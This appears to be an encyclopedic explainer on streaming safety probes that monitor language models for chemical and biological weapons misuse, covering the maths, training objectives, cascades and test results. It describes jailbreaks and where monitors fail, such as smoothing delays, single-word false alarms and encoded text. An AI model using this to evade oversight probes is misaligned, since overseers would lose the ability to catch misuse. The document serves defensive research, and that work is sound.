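# Streaming safety probes for detecting chemical and biological misuse of language models

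## What a streaming safety probe is and why it is used for chemical and biological hazards

A streaming safety probe is a small classifier that monitors a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as the model writes an answer. At each step, the probe uses numbers the model has already computed internally to score how likely the exchange (the user's input and the model's response) is to be harmful. If the score passes a set limit, the system stops the answer or sends the exchange to a slower check that uses more computation.

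Developers use probes against several kinds of misuse, including attempts to get help with a chemical or biological weapon. In safety policies, these weapons fall under CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written or co-written much of the published research on probes for this purpose, so a good part of the evidence comes from a developer testing its own safeguards.

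### How a probe turns text into a score

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Chat services commonly show the answer to the user as it grows. Streaming classification means judging the exchange during this process, without seeing what comes next.

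The model processes the incoming text through a stack of layers to produce the probabilities. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, or about 188,000 activations per token. The software normally uses these activations only to compute the text that follows, then discards them.

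A linear probe reduces this long list to a single number. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$z_t = w_1 a_{t,1} + w_2 a_{t,2} + \dots + w_n a_{t,n} + b$$

The *a* terms are the activations at token *t*, the *w* terms are the weights and *b* is the constant. The result is the logit, the probe's raw score. A standard formula, $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-z_t})$, converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 2 to about 88% and −4 to about 2%. A logit above 0 means "more likely harmful than not".

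To find the weights, developers run the model on thousands of exchanges that carry a label, harmful or harmless. They record the activations and adjust the weights until the scores agree with the labels as well as possible. The language model itself stays as it was. (The labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a verdict after every token, a mismatch that calls for special training objectives.)

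A weighted sum can do this job because the network has already put the information into a form that is easier to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and gives this explanation. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, but the form of that information can change. In the paper's example, the raw bytes of an image file hold at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but only the picture lets a person see quickly that there is a lion in it. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe at each of a series of depths in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The probes were equally simple, but the error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point probed. They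 liken probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which measure it without influencing it.

A probe on a language model depends on how the model has interpreted the text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on encoded text. The probes did little better than chance when the model could not decode the text. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to decode it, a probe worked almost as well as on plain text, without being retrained. This limitation is less serious because a model that cannot decode a request can hardly give a useful answer to it.

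A probe learns whatever pattern best separates the harmful from the harmless examples in its training data, and part of that pattern may be only alarming vocabulary. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, therefore goes further than the evidence when it likens Claude's activations to "gut intuitions".

A streaming system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so the highest score anywhere in the answer determines the outcome. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty for an earlier kind of classifier. The CBRN exchanges that He and colleagues used average about 3,000 tokens, which gives a probe about 3,000 chances to raise a false alarm in a single harmless conversation of that length. Stopping can also fail, as in one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, where a programming error let users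 receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

### Refusal training, external classifiers and probes

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, separates measures that change the model from measures that surround it in use, such as monitoring and access control. Refusal training is the first kind. Developers train the model by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for declining such requests. This adds no separate system to run, and it would be enough if users could not bypass it.

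It does not hold up well enough. The problem is the jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets around a model's safeguards and elicits harmful information. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced Sharma and colleagues' paper, the company trains Claude to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons, and models remain vulnerable all the same. Sharma and colleagues measured the gap with jailbreaks that they had kept out of their classifiers' training data. Without classifiers, the model refused 14% of them. With classifiers, it refused more than 95%. (The test consisted of deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, so 14% is no estimate of how often Claude refuses a plainly worded harmful question.)

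*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also considers current training techniques not robust enough to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that methods for training models to resist attack improved during 2025, but skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. After a general test of commercial models, the security vendor Cisco concluded in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that none was safe enough to eliminate the risk from a persistent attacker. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes whether training can ever make models reliably resist attacks as an open question.

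Building more robustness into the main model risks side effects on its performance, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic. It also complicates an already complex training process and makes the model harder to patch when someone finds a new attack.

An external classifier is a separate language model that judges whether a text is harmful, without changing the guarded model. Developers either give it written instructions or fine-tune it on labelled examples. It can interpret text in context as a language model does, but it adds the cost of running a second model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. A smaller classifier costs less. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the extra cost at about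 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A probe also leaves the guarded model unchanged, but it needs no second language model. The guarded model has already done most of the computation by turning the text into activations, so the probe only has to compute the weighted sum. This takes so little extra computation that a developer can apply a probe to every token of every exchange, which is the main reason for the interest in the method.

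Despite this saving, a probe can be run only by someone with access to the model's internals. Weights fitted to one model's activations don't work on an unrelated model, so each new model needs a new probe. A probe computes only a weighted sum, so it cannot reason about context itself and can use only what the guarded model's activations already reflect.

Anthropic researchers have given different answers on whether a probe is harder to deceive than an external classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic later argued that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can trick a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. Both arguments are plausible, and only tests with attackers who adapt to the defense can show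 which is right.

Because each safeguard fails in some cases, developers use several at once, an approach the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth. For chemical and biological weapons, an Anthropic risk report lists measures including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty program and threat intelligence. A probe is one component of this approach and does not replace the other safeguards.

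### Why chemistry and biology are hard cases

A detector for chemical and biological misuse should be sensitive, because a missed attack could be catastrophic. But harmless traffic on these subjects looks much like harmful traffic, so a sensitive detector will also block much of the harmless traffic.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes capability thresholds beyond which a model could enable "extreme harms" if its developer released it without additional safeguards. Some models have come close enough to such thresholds for developers to act. As a precaution, Anthropic activated stricter protections against CBRN misuse when it released Claude Opus 4. In an assessment quoted by Kramár and colleagues, Google found that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model gives detailed technical knowledge of CBRN subjects and real help with some stages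 of some routes to harm.

A single leaked answer does not bring someone close to building a weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model seriously helps a non-expert only if it meets three conditions: its information is reliably correct, since the person cannot check it; it helps with the great majority of the questions that come up along the way; and its answers are detailed and specific. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that in effect remove a model's safeguards by getting past them on most harmful questions in a domain.

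Harmless requests are harder to define than dangerous ones, because toxicologists, vaccine researchers and students preparing for exams all use words that also appear in dangerous requests. The written rules in Sharma and colleagues' system permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Vocabulary alone cannot separate permitted requests from prohibited ones, because the difference depends on what the answer would enable someone to do.

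Probes have struggled with this distinction. He and colleagues found that the verdicts of existing streaming probes often depend on a few high-scoring tokens, so a sensitive term in an innocent conversation can set off an alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had already included a substantial amount of harmless science in their training data, but false alarms persisted.

Human investigators can also find intent hard to judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. The people involved in the biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The company withheld their names partly because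 it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If a full investigation leaves the purpose unclear, a probe that scores a conversation halfway through will sometimes flag legitimate work and sometimes miss misuse.

### Measuring accuracy when harm is rare

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful exchanges that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the score at which the classifier flags an exchange increases both rates.

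When harmful exchanges are rare, even a probe with an FPR of 1% can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a service handles one million exchanges, of which ten are harmful, and that its probe has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The probe catches nine of the ten harmful exchanges but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged exchanges is harmful.

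A service that refused every flagged exchange would turn away 10,000 legitimate requests to stop nine harmful ones, and scientists would bear much of the burden. That is too many mistaken refusals, but the same probe may still be good enough to select exchanges for an external classifier, which would then examine about 10,000 exchanges instead of a million. This arrangement is called a cascade. The escalation rate is the share of traffic that the probe passes on, about 1% in the example, and the refusal rate is the share that the system blocks. If the external classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless exchanges it received, about 100 mistaken refusals would remain, or 0.01% of all traffic.

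The last figure is optimistic if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, since a language model may misclassify the same conversations about toxins that the probe does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also point out that in a cascade, a harmful exchange never reaches the stronger classifier if the probe scores it as safe. Developers therefore have reason to set the probe's alarm threshold low and accept many false alarms at this stage.

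Researchers often compare classifiers using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a single alarm threshold. They vary the threshold, plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and measure the area under the curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

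The AUROC is a poor guide for rare harms. Nine tenths of the horizontal axis lies at FPRs above 10%, which in the example would mean more than 100,000 false alarms, so the AUROC mostly reflects settings that few services would choose. The TPR at a single low FPR avoids this problem but is noisy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use log-space AUROC, which restricts the curve to FPRs between 0.1% and 10% and puts that axis on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The result is in effect an average TPR over the FPRs that matter in practice. Random guessing scores about 2%.

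A high AUROC alone does not show that a probe is ready for use. On He and colleagues' biology tests, their probe for Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, has a near-perfect AUROC of 98.21% but a log-space AUROC of 82.15%. The second figure means that the probe misses nearly a fifth of the harmful exchanges, averaged over the low range of false positive rates.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to probes

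The probes now in use grew out of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025. It consisted of two fine-tuned language models: an input classifier that processed the user's prompt, and an output classifier that scored the partial answer at every token and halted it when the score crossed a threshold.

Constitutional classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The researchers had a model without refusal training write questions across all the listed categories, with both harmful and harmless answers. They varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak. Automated attacks supplied more examples, and ordinary harmless text helped keep false alarms down. When a new threat appears, the developer can update the list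 and generate new training data.

Paid testers attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but it refused far too many harmless requests for general use. A later version was more practical. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million requests. The extra computing applied to all traffic, nearly all of which was harmless.

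The output classifier computed its score with a linear layer, a weighted sum of activations, attached to its own language model. A probe instead applies such a sum to the activations of the guarded model, so it needs no second language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried this in 2025 for questions about biological weapons. Their better probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and added almost no computation. However, these probes judged only the user's prompt, and the recorded attacks in the test had targeted other systems.

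In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues extended the method to the model's answer. Their probe scores the exchange at every token, using activations from all layers, and is the first stage of a cascade that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. It evaluates input and output together because attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the two original classifiers. In the same month Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had deployed probes in Gemini. Those probes target cyberattacks rather than weapons, and the study covers only user inputs, so its relevance to chemical and biological misuse is indirect.

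More recent work has tried to make streaming probes steadier. In April 2026, He and colleagues proposed a probe that judges text harmful only when several stretches support that verdict, to prevent alarms over single words. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a probe that scores answers as the language model Ling-3.0 freely generates them, whereas many tests use finished transcripts. Its developers compared it with external classifiers, including one built for streaming, on general safety benchmarks but not on a set devoted to chemistry or biology.

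## How a probe is trained to judge an answer before it is finished

Developers usually label each training exchange as a whole, harmful or harmless, but the trained probe has to produce a score after every token. A harmful exchange can open with several hundred tokens of ordinary chemistry, and the label does not show where the dangerous part begins. He and colleagues point out that most tokens in a harmful exchange are benign. Copying the exchange's label onto every token would therefore mislabel most of the tokens in harmful exchanges.

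Finer labels would remove the mismatch. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label on every token. The paper used a language model to label whole sentences, then marked the content words of each harmful sentence as harmful. A manual inspection described in the *SingProbe Technical Report* found substantial noise in FineHarm. The report's more basic objection is that harm usually lies in how words combine, so a token on its own often has no stable label. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector that needs no token labels, adds that such labels are expensive and that detectors trained on them overfit, picking up quirks of the training data that do not recur elsewhere.

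*Predict, Don't React* (2026) takes another approach with StreamGuard, an external classifier that predicts how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished text would be. The researchers create training targets by sampling continuations of the same partial text and estimating their expected harm. This avoids having to mark where the harm begins, but generating the continuations requires extra computation. The SingProbe developers rejected a similar procedure, used for a classifier called Qwen3Guard-Stream, because generating and judging several continuations for every partial text takes too much computation.

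The probes built for chemical and biological misuse are still trained with a single label for each exchange. Their developers changed the training objective so that the label of a harmful exchange affects mainly the passages that made it harmful.

### Two exchanges with the same opening

The standard objective for a yes-or-no classifier is binary cross-entropy. For a label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a predicted probability of harm *p*, the loss is

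$$\ell(y,p) = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A prediction that an exchange is 99% likely to be harmful gives a loss of 0.01 if it is harmful and 4.6 if it is harmless. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the average loss.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a small example to show why this objective fails when every token inherits the label of its exchange. Two exchanges, A and B, share a harmless opening, such as an explanation of how enzymes work. A then turns harmful, so its label is 1, while B stays harmless and is labeled 0.

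A language model's activations at any token depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical throughout the shared opening, and the probe must give both exchanges the same probability, *p*, there. The combined loss at each token of the opening is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probability for a harmless explanation of enzymes up to 50%, a logit of 0.

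As a forecast, 50% is correct, since one of the two exchanges turns harmful. In general, if a fraction *q* of the training exchanges with a given opening are harmful, the loss is smallest at *p* = *q*. But *q* depends on how the developer put the training set together. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues split their roughly 70,000 training prompts evenly between harmful and harmless, whereas harmful requests are a tiny share of real traffic. A streaming safeguard also has to detect whether the text so far is harmful, rather than predict whether the exchange will turn harmful, because one high score is enough to stop the answer.

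### Smoothing the scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues start from an ordinary linear probe. They take the activations from every layer at token *t* and join them end to end into one long list, $\psi_t$. With *W* for the probe's weights and *b* for its constant, the logit for that token is

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

The weights are the same at every position. What changes from token to token is the activations, which already reflect the preceding text.

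These long lists are awkward to store. The 46-layer model described earlier produces 188,000 activations per token, so an exchange of 3,000 tokens yields about 565 million numbers, or more than a gigabyte at two bytes each. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to load them from storage. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes use a single layer, instead recommend saving the activations to disk once and then trying many probe designs on them.

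Single-token logits are noisy, so the next step in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' method replaces each one with the average of the latest *M* logits:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They use *M* = 16 and call this a sliding window mean. A lone high score now counts for one sixteenth of the result. If fifteen tokens score −4, the remaining one would have to score above +60 to bring the average above zero. Their tests favored a window of about this length over both shorter and much longer ones. The first 15 positions have no full window behind them, so the loss leaves them out. (For an exchange shorter than 16 tokens, the probe averages whatever is there and makes one prediction.)

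Smoothing alone does not solve the problem of the shared opening, which may run for hundreds of tokens. For this the researchers weight the loss. They compute the cross-entropy at every position, then combine the results using weights that depend on the probe's own scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} u_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad u_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

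Here *T* is the length of the exchange and σ is the standard conversion from a logit to a probability. The formula for $u_t$, a softmax, gives positive weights that add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the score. The weights concentrate on the highest-scoring window when the constant τ, called the temperature, is near 0, and they even out as τ becomes very large. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use τ = 1.

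Suppose that the probe scores each of the first 100 windows of an exchange at −4 and each of the last 10 at +3. These scores are right if the exchange starts harmless and ends harmful, but the last 10 are a false alarm if the whole exchange is harmless.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the scores are right) | 3.66 | 0.08 |
| Harmless (the scores contain a false alarm) | 0.29 | 3.02 |

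With equal weights, the loss is high when the probe is right and low when it raises a false alarm. In the harmful exchange, the 100 correct scores in the opening count as errors because the whole exchange is labeled "harmful". In the harmless exchange, the false alarm adds little to the loss because it is averaged over 110 windows. Softmax weights reverse this by giving the ten high-scoring windows a combined 99% of the weight. The opening then has little effect on the loss if the exchange is harmful, and the false alarm accounts for nearly all the loss if it is harmless.

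The weighting also ensures that training on exchanges A and B together lowers the scores of the opening, as it should. In A, the harmful ending gets nearly all the weight, so the label "harmful" barely raises the opening's scores. In B, no later passage outweighs the opening, so the opening keeps a normal share of the weight and the label "harmless" lowers its scores.

This works only if high scores get more weight than low ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues considered giving more weight to any confident score, high or low. That would bring back the original problem, because a probe that was rightly confident that an opening was harmless would incur a large loss whenever the exchange later turned harmful.

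The SingProbe developers found some independent support for the objective. They trained probes with the same data and architecture but different losses, and measured how well each separated harmful from harmless tokens. Averaged over three test sets, the token-level AUROC was 92.3% with equal weights and 94.8% with their reproduction of the softmax weights. The comparison supports the reasoning about openings, but it used general safety data, so it doesn't show how large the gain is for chemistry or biology.

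The same developers also warn that the method's weights come from the probe's own scores, which mean little when training begins. A token that scores high by chance can get a large weight, and training may then reinforce that score. SingProbe's loss therefore uses nearly equal weights at first and concentrates them only as the predicted probabilities spread apart. In the comparison just described, this correction raised the token-level AUROC by less than 0.1 percentage points, so early noise seems to do little lasting damage.

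Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tried two objectives that copy the behavior of a streaming safeguard more directly. One sets the prediction at each token to the highest probability so far, just as an answer stays stopped once the system stops it. Only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights, which can make training unreliable. The other, which Sharma and colleagues had proposed for their classifiers, starts with the ordinary token predictions and gradually shifts to that running maximum. Both gave weaker probes than the smoothed softmax loss.

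Soft labels, which are degrees of harmfulness assigned by a fine-tuned classifier, worked about as well as yes-or-no labels for training the probe. About a quarter of the available exchanges was enough, and adding more did not improve the probe.

### Averaging several suspicious windows

Because the softmax weights grow exponentially, one high-scoring stretch of text can dominate the loss. He and colleagues argue that this teaches the probe to look for individual words that suggest harm. In a harmful training exchange, the name of a pathogen may be the easiest thing to detect, and a probe that scores it highly already has a low loss. In one resulting false alarm, a user writing a science fiction novel wants names for fictional diseases. The message mentions "Neo-Ebola", and a probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss flags it.

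He and colleagues keep the 16-token windows but replace the weighted loss. For each training exchange they pick the *K* windows with the highest scores, average those scores, and compute a single cross-entropy loss from the result:

$$S = \frac{\bar z_{(1)} + \bar z_{(2)} + \dots + \bar z_{(K)}}{K}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Top-}K} = \ell\big(y,\sigma(S)\big)$$

Here $\bar z_{(1)}$ is the highest window score in the exchange, $\bar z_{(2)}$ the second highest and so on, and *K* is 8. To get a low loss on a harmful exchange, the probe now has to give high scores to several windows, not just recognize one brief cue. On a harmless exchange, the eight highest scores must have a low average. He and colleagues found that results improved as they raised *K* from 4 to 8 but got worse at 16, and they attributed the decline to weak or irrelevant windows diluting the evidence.

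*OwlSight* (2026) uses a similar rule in a monitor for the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. The monitor converts the window scores to probabilities and averages the two highest, again with only one label for the whole text.

Top-K pooling requires less separate evidence than its description suggests. A new 16-token window starts at every token, so neighboring windows share 15 tokens, and the eight chosen windows can overlap. A single high-scoring token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount. The average of the top eight therefore rises as much as the maximum does, and only the sliding mean dilutes a spike this short.

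Some of the method's advantage may come from how it treats long exchanges. Suppose a harmless conversation has 3,000 windows, of which eight score +1 and the rest −4. Softmax weighting gives those eight windows only about 28% of the total weight, because the others are so numerous. Top-K pooling bases the entire loss on the eight, however long the conversation is, so it corrects a moderate false alarm in a long text more strongly. Exchanges about chemical and biological weapons tend to be long. He and colleagues themselves attribute the advantage to the spreading of evidence across windows.

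They add a second term to the loss, a variance penalty, to discourage isolated peaks. It measures how far the window scores spread around their average, counting high-scoring windows more heavily:

$$q_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/\tau_s), \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_t q_t \bar z_t}{\sum_t q_t}, \qquad V = \frac{\sum_t q_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t q_t}$$

The weight $q_t$ is close to 1 for a window with a very high score and close to 0 for one with a very low score. The temperature $\tau_s$, set to 2, controls how gradual the change is. (The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominators to prevent division by zero.) The complete loss is

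$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Top-}K} + \lambda(1-y)V$$

with λ = 0.01. The factor (1 − *y*) is 1 for harmless exchanges and 0 for harmful ones, so the penalty applies only to harmless exchanges.

If every window of a harmless conversation scores −4, the variance is zero. If 8 windows out of 100 rise to +1 because of an alarming word, *V* is about 5.4 and the penalty is 0.054. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering those scores toward the rest. The penalty is small compared with the Top-K term, which is about 1.3 for the same conversation. Because the probe uses one set of weights for all text, the penalty also affects how it scores harmful exchanges. He and colleagues measured less variation in those scores too, even though the penalty had never been applied to them.

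The researchers also tried the penalty on all exchanges, and this hurt detection. A harmful exchange can rightly produce uneven scores, because it may contain a dangerous request, then harmless background, then dangerous detail. To make those scores more even, training has to lower the peaks that reveal the harm or raise the scores of the harmless text between them. In the chemical tests, the researchers combined the penalty with three ways of pooling scores on three language models. In all nine combinations, detection was worse when the penalty applied to every exchange than when it applied only to harmless ones, although several differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

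### Learned weights within a window

Kramár and colleagues combine token scores in a third way, with the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. They built it for prompts rather than answers. Prompts to Gemini can be up to about a million tokens long, and a harmful request may be a small part of one. Averaging the scores over the whole prompt hides such a request. Taking the highest single-token score finds it, but in their tests this could also cause many false alarms on long harmless prompts.

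Their probe uses activations from one layer in the middle of the model. A small neural network first converts the activations at each token into a shorter list, $y_j$. From this list the probe computes two numbers: a value $v_j$, which works like a logit, and an attention score $m_j$, which determines how much the token counts. It then takes a weighted average over a window of ten tokens:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{m_j}v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{m_j}}$$

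The final score is the largest $\bar v_t$ in the prompt. By default the probe has ten attention heads, each with its own learned values and attention scores, so different heads can respond to different signs of harm.

The attention scores let the probe give more weight to informative words than to filler, but they also make it easier for a single word to dominate a window's score. If nine tokens have a value of −4 and one has a value of +6, a plain average gives −3. But if the alarming token's attention score is 5 points higher than the others', it gets 94% of the weight and the window's score is about +5.4. The sliding mean always smooths out such spikes, whereas whether this kind of window does so depends on what the probe has learned from its harmless examples.

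The rolling-window probe from Kramár and colleagues can run token by token, although they did not study whether a probe should flag an answer partway through. It needs to store only the latest ten values and attention scores for each head, and the highest result so far. In an appendix, they also show how to update an attention average over an entire text from two stored numbers per head, without returning to earlier tokens. He and colleagues later trained a version of the rolling-window probe on complete exchanges about chemical and biological weapons, so the design has had some testing outside its original purpose.

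### Smoothing while the model writes

The losses described above apply only during training, because softmax weights and Top-K pooling need the scores of the whole exchange, which do not exist while the model is still writing. During generation, the probes of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues and of He and colleagues instead compute a weighted sum at each token, update a running average and compare that average with a threshold. They do not count suspicious windows at this stage, so only the learned weights and the running average can keep a single word from triggering them.

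Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use an exponential moving average at this stage instead of the sliding mean:

$$s_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)s_{t-1}$$

Each new average combines the latest logit, weighted by γ (between 0 and 1), with the previous average, weighted by 1 − γ, so the influence of older tokens fades gradually. The system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a sliding mean would need the last 16 logits. The researchers switched to the moving average for convenience and did not try training with it. They do not report the value of γ.

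The method goes back to 2025 work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on a related problem. Their probe, trained on activations averaged over whole prompts, did poorly on long inputs in which only a small part was dangerous. They kept the trained weights but scored each token separately, smoothed the scores with a moving average (γ = 0.5) and took the highest smoothed score. They chose 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments, whereas He et al. use 0.1.

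The difference matters when a single word looks alarming. Suppose that every token of a harmless text has a logit of −4, so that the moving average has settled at −4, and then one alarming word, counted here as a single token, has a logit of +6. With γ = 0.5 the average becomes

$$0.5\times 6 + 0.5\times(-4) = +1$$

It crosses zero, and a system with its threshold at zero stops the answer. With γ = 0.1 the result is

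$$0.1\times 6 + 0.9\times(-4) = -3$$

The average stays well below zero and drifts back toward −4 as the harmless text continues. In the first case, the average would also fall, to −1.5 at the next token, but the answer has already stopped by then.

The 2025 version averaged probabilities instead of logits. In the same example, with γ = 0.5, its average would reach only about 51%. A probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much one token can change the average. Logits are unbounded, so a probe that averages them needs either stronger smoothing or weights that keep extreme scores rare.

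Stronger smoothing also delays the response to text that really is harmful. The table extends the example to two harmful passages, each of which begins after a long run of tokens at −4. Every token scores +6 in the first passage and +1 in the second, where the signs of harm are weaker.

| Smoothing | Highest score after one word at +6 | Tokens needed to cross zero at +6 | Tokens needed to cross zero at +1 |
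|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving average, γ = 0.5 | +1 | 1 | 3 |
| Moving average, γ = 0.1 | −3 | 5 | 16 |
| Sliding mean of 16 tokens | −3.4 | 7 | 13 |

With γ = 0.1, the probe does not flag the single word, but it flags an obviously harmful passage only after five tokens and a less obvious one only after sixteen. A user who sees the answer as it is generated receives those tokens before it stops. A very short harmful passage might end before the average reaches the threshold. These scores are invented, and the delay in a real system also depends on how the probe scores actual text and how quickly the software acts on a flag.

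The table also shows that γ = 0.1 smooths about as much as the 16-token window used in training. The scores in the sliding mean are 7.5 tokens old on average. In the moving average, their average age is (1 − γ)/γ, which is 9 tokens at γ = 0.1 and 1 token at γ = 0.5, about the same as in a three-token window. A probe trained on 16-token averages but run at γ = 0.5 therefore works with much noisier scores than it was trained on. This may be one reason He and colleagues found that detection got steadily worse as they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They themselves explain the result by noting that a smaller γ lets the probe use evidence from a longer stretch of text.

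A developer could also prevent the false alarm at γ = 0.5 by raising the threshold from zero to +2. The single word would then pass, and the system would still stop the passage scoring +6 after two tokens. But it would never stop the passage scoring +1, however long it ran, because a higher threshold screens out weak signals even when they last. Stronger smoothing screens out brief signals instead, so it is the better remedy for alarms over single words, provided that real harm tends to last for more than a few tokens.

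Neither remedy helps when harmless text looks alarming for a long time. He and colleagues report that their probe still does worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, where the scores can stay high from one sentence to the next. It also failed on conversations in which users wanted tips for a video game about spreading a disease. Those conversations return to the subject repeatedly, so averaging over more tokens does not lower the score.

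## Tests on recorded jailbreaks and harmless science questions

Researchers usually test a probe on recorded text before anyone attacks it directly. They collect attacks that people or programs produced earlier, add harmless texts, run the guarded model on both and record the probe's scores. The test is static because nobody changes an attack in response to the probe. It is easy to repeat, so researchers rely on it to compare training objectives, layers and kinds of activation.

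A probe's test results depend as much on the harmless texts as on the attacks, because developers set the probe's threshold so that it flags only a small share of the harmless texts. If these texts look nothing like attacks, the threshold can be low and the probe catches nearly every attack. The same probe can catch far fewer attacks when the harmless texts are conversations about biology.

### Attacks recorded against Claude

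Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2025, limited to biological weapons. They trained on their roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on about 6,500 other harmful ones. They made about 4,000 of these by disguising a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, using some methods that were not in the training data. The other 2,500 came from paid testers who had attacked the original Constitutional Classifiers. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a public set with many requests that only sound harmful, so they expected more false alarms than in ordinary use.

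The tests compared the probes with dedicated classifiers of four sizes, which used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier. The moving-average version, which uses the same weights, did better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one, so the improvement came entirely from how it combines the scores.

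A suffix probe, which adds an instruction after the prompt asking the model whether the text contains harmful biological information and reads the activations at the end of that instruction, did about as well. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later studied why such instructions help, using 13 public test sets of jailbreaks, prompt injections (planted instructions that hijack a model) and ordinary chat. On test sets left out of training, an instruction to classify the prompt raised AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked as well as naming "malicious" and "benign". The technique reads the prompt once, so it does not monitor an answer as the model writes it.

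Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier, and it performed about as well as the 25% classifier. But its loss on text resembling the training data was much higher than that of fully trained classifiers with the same test results, so performance on familiar data was a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar attacks.

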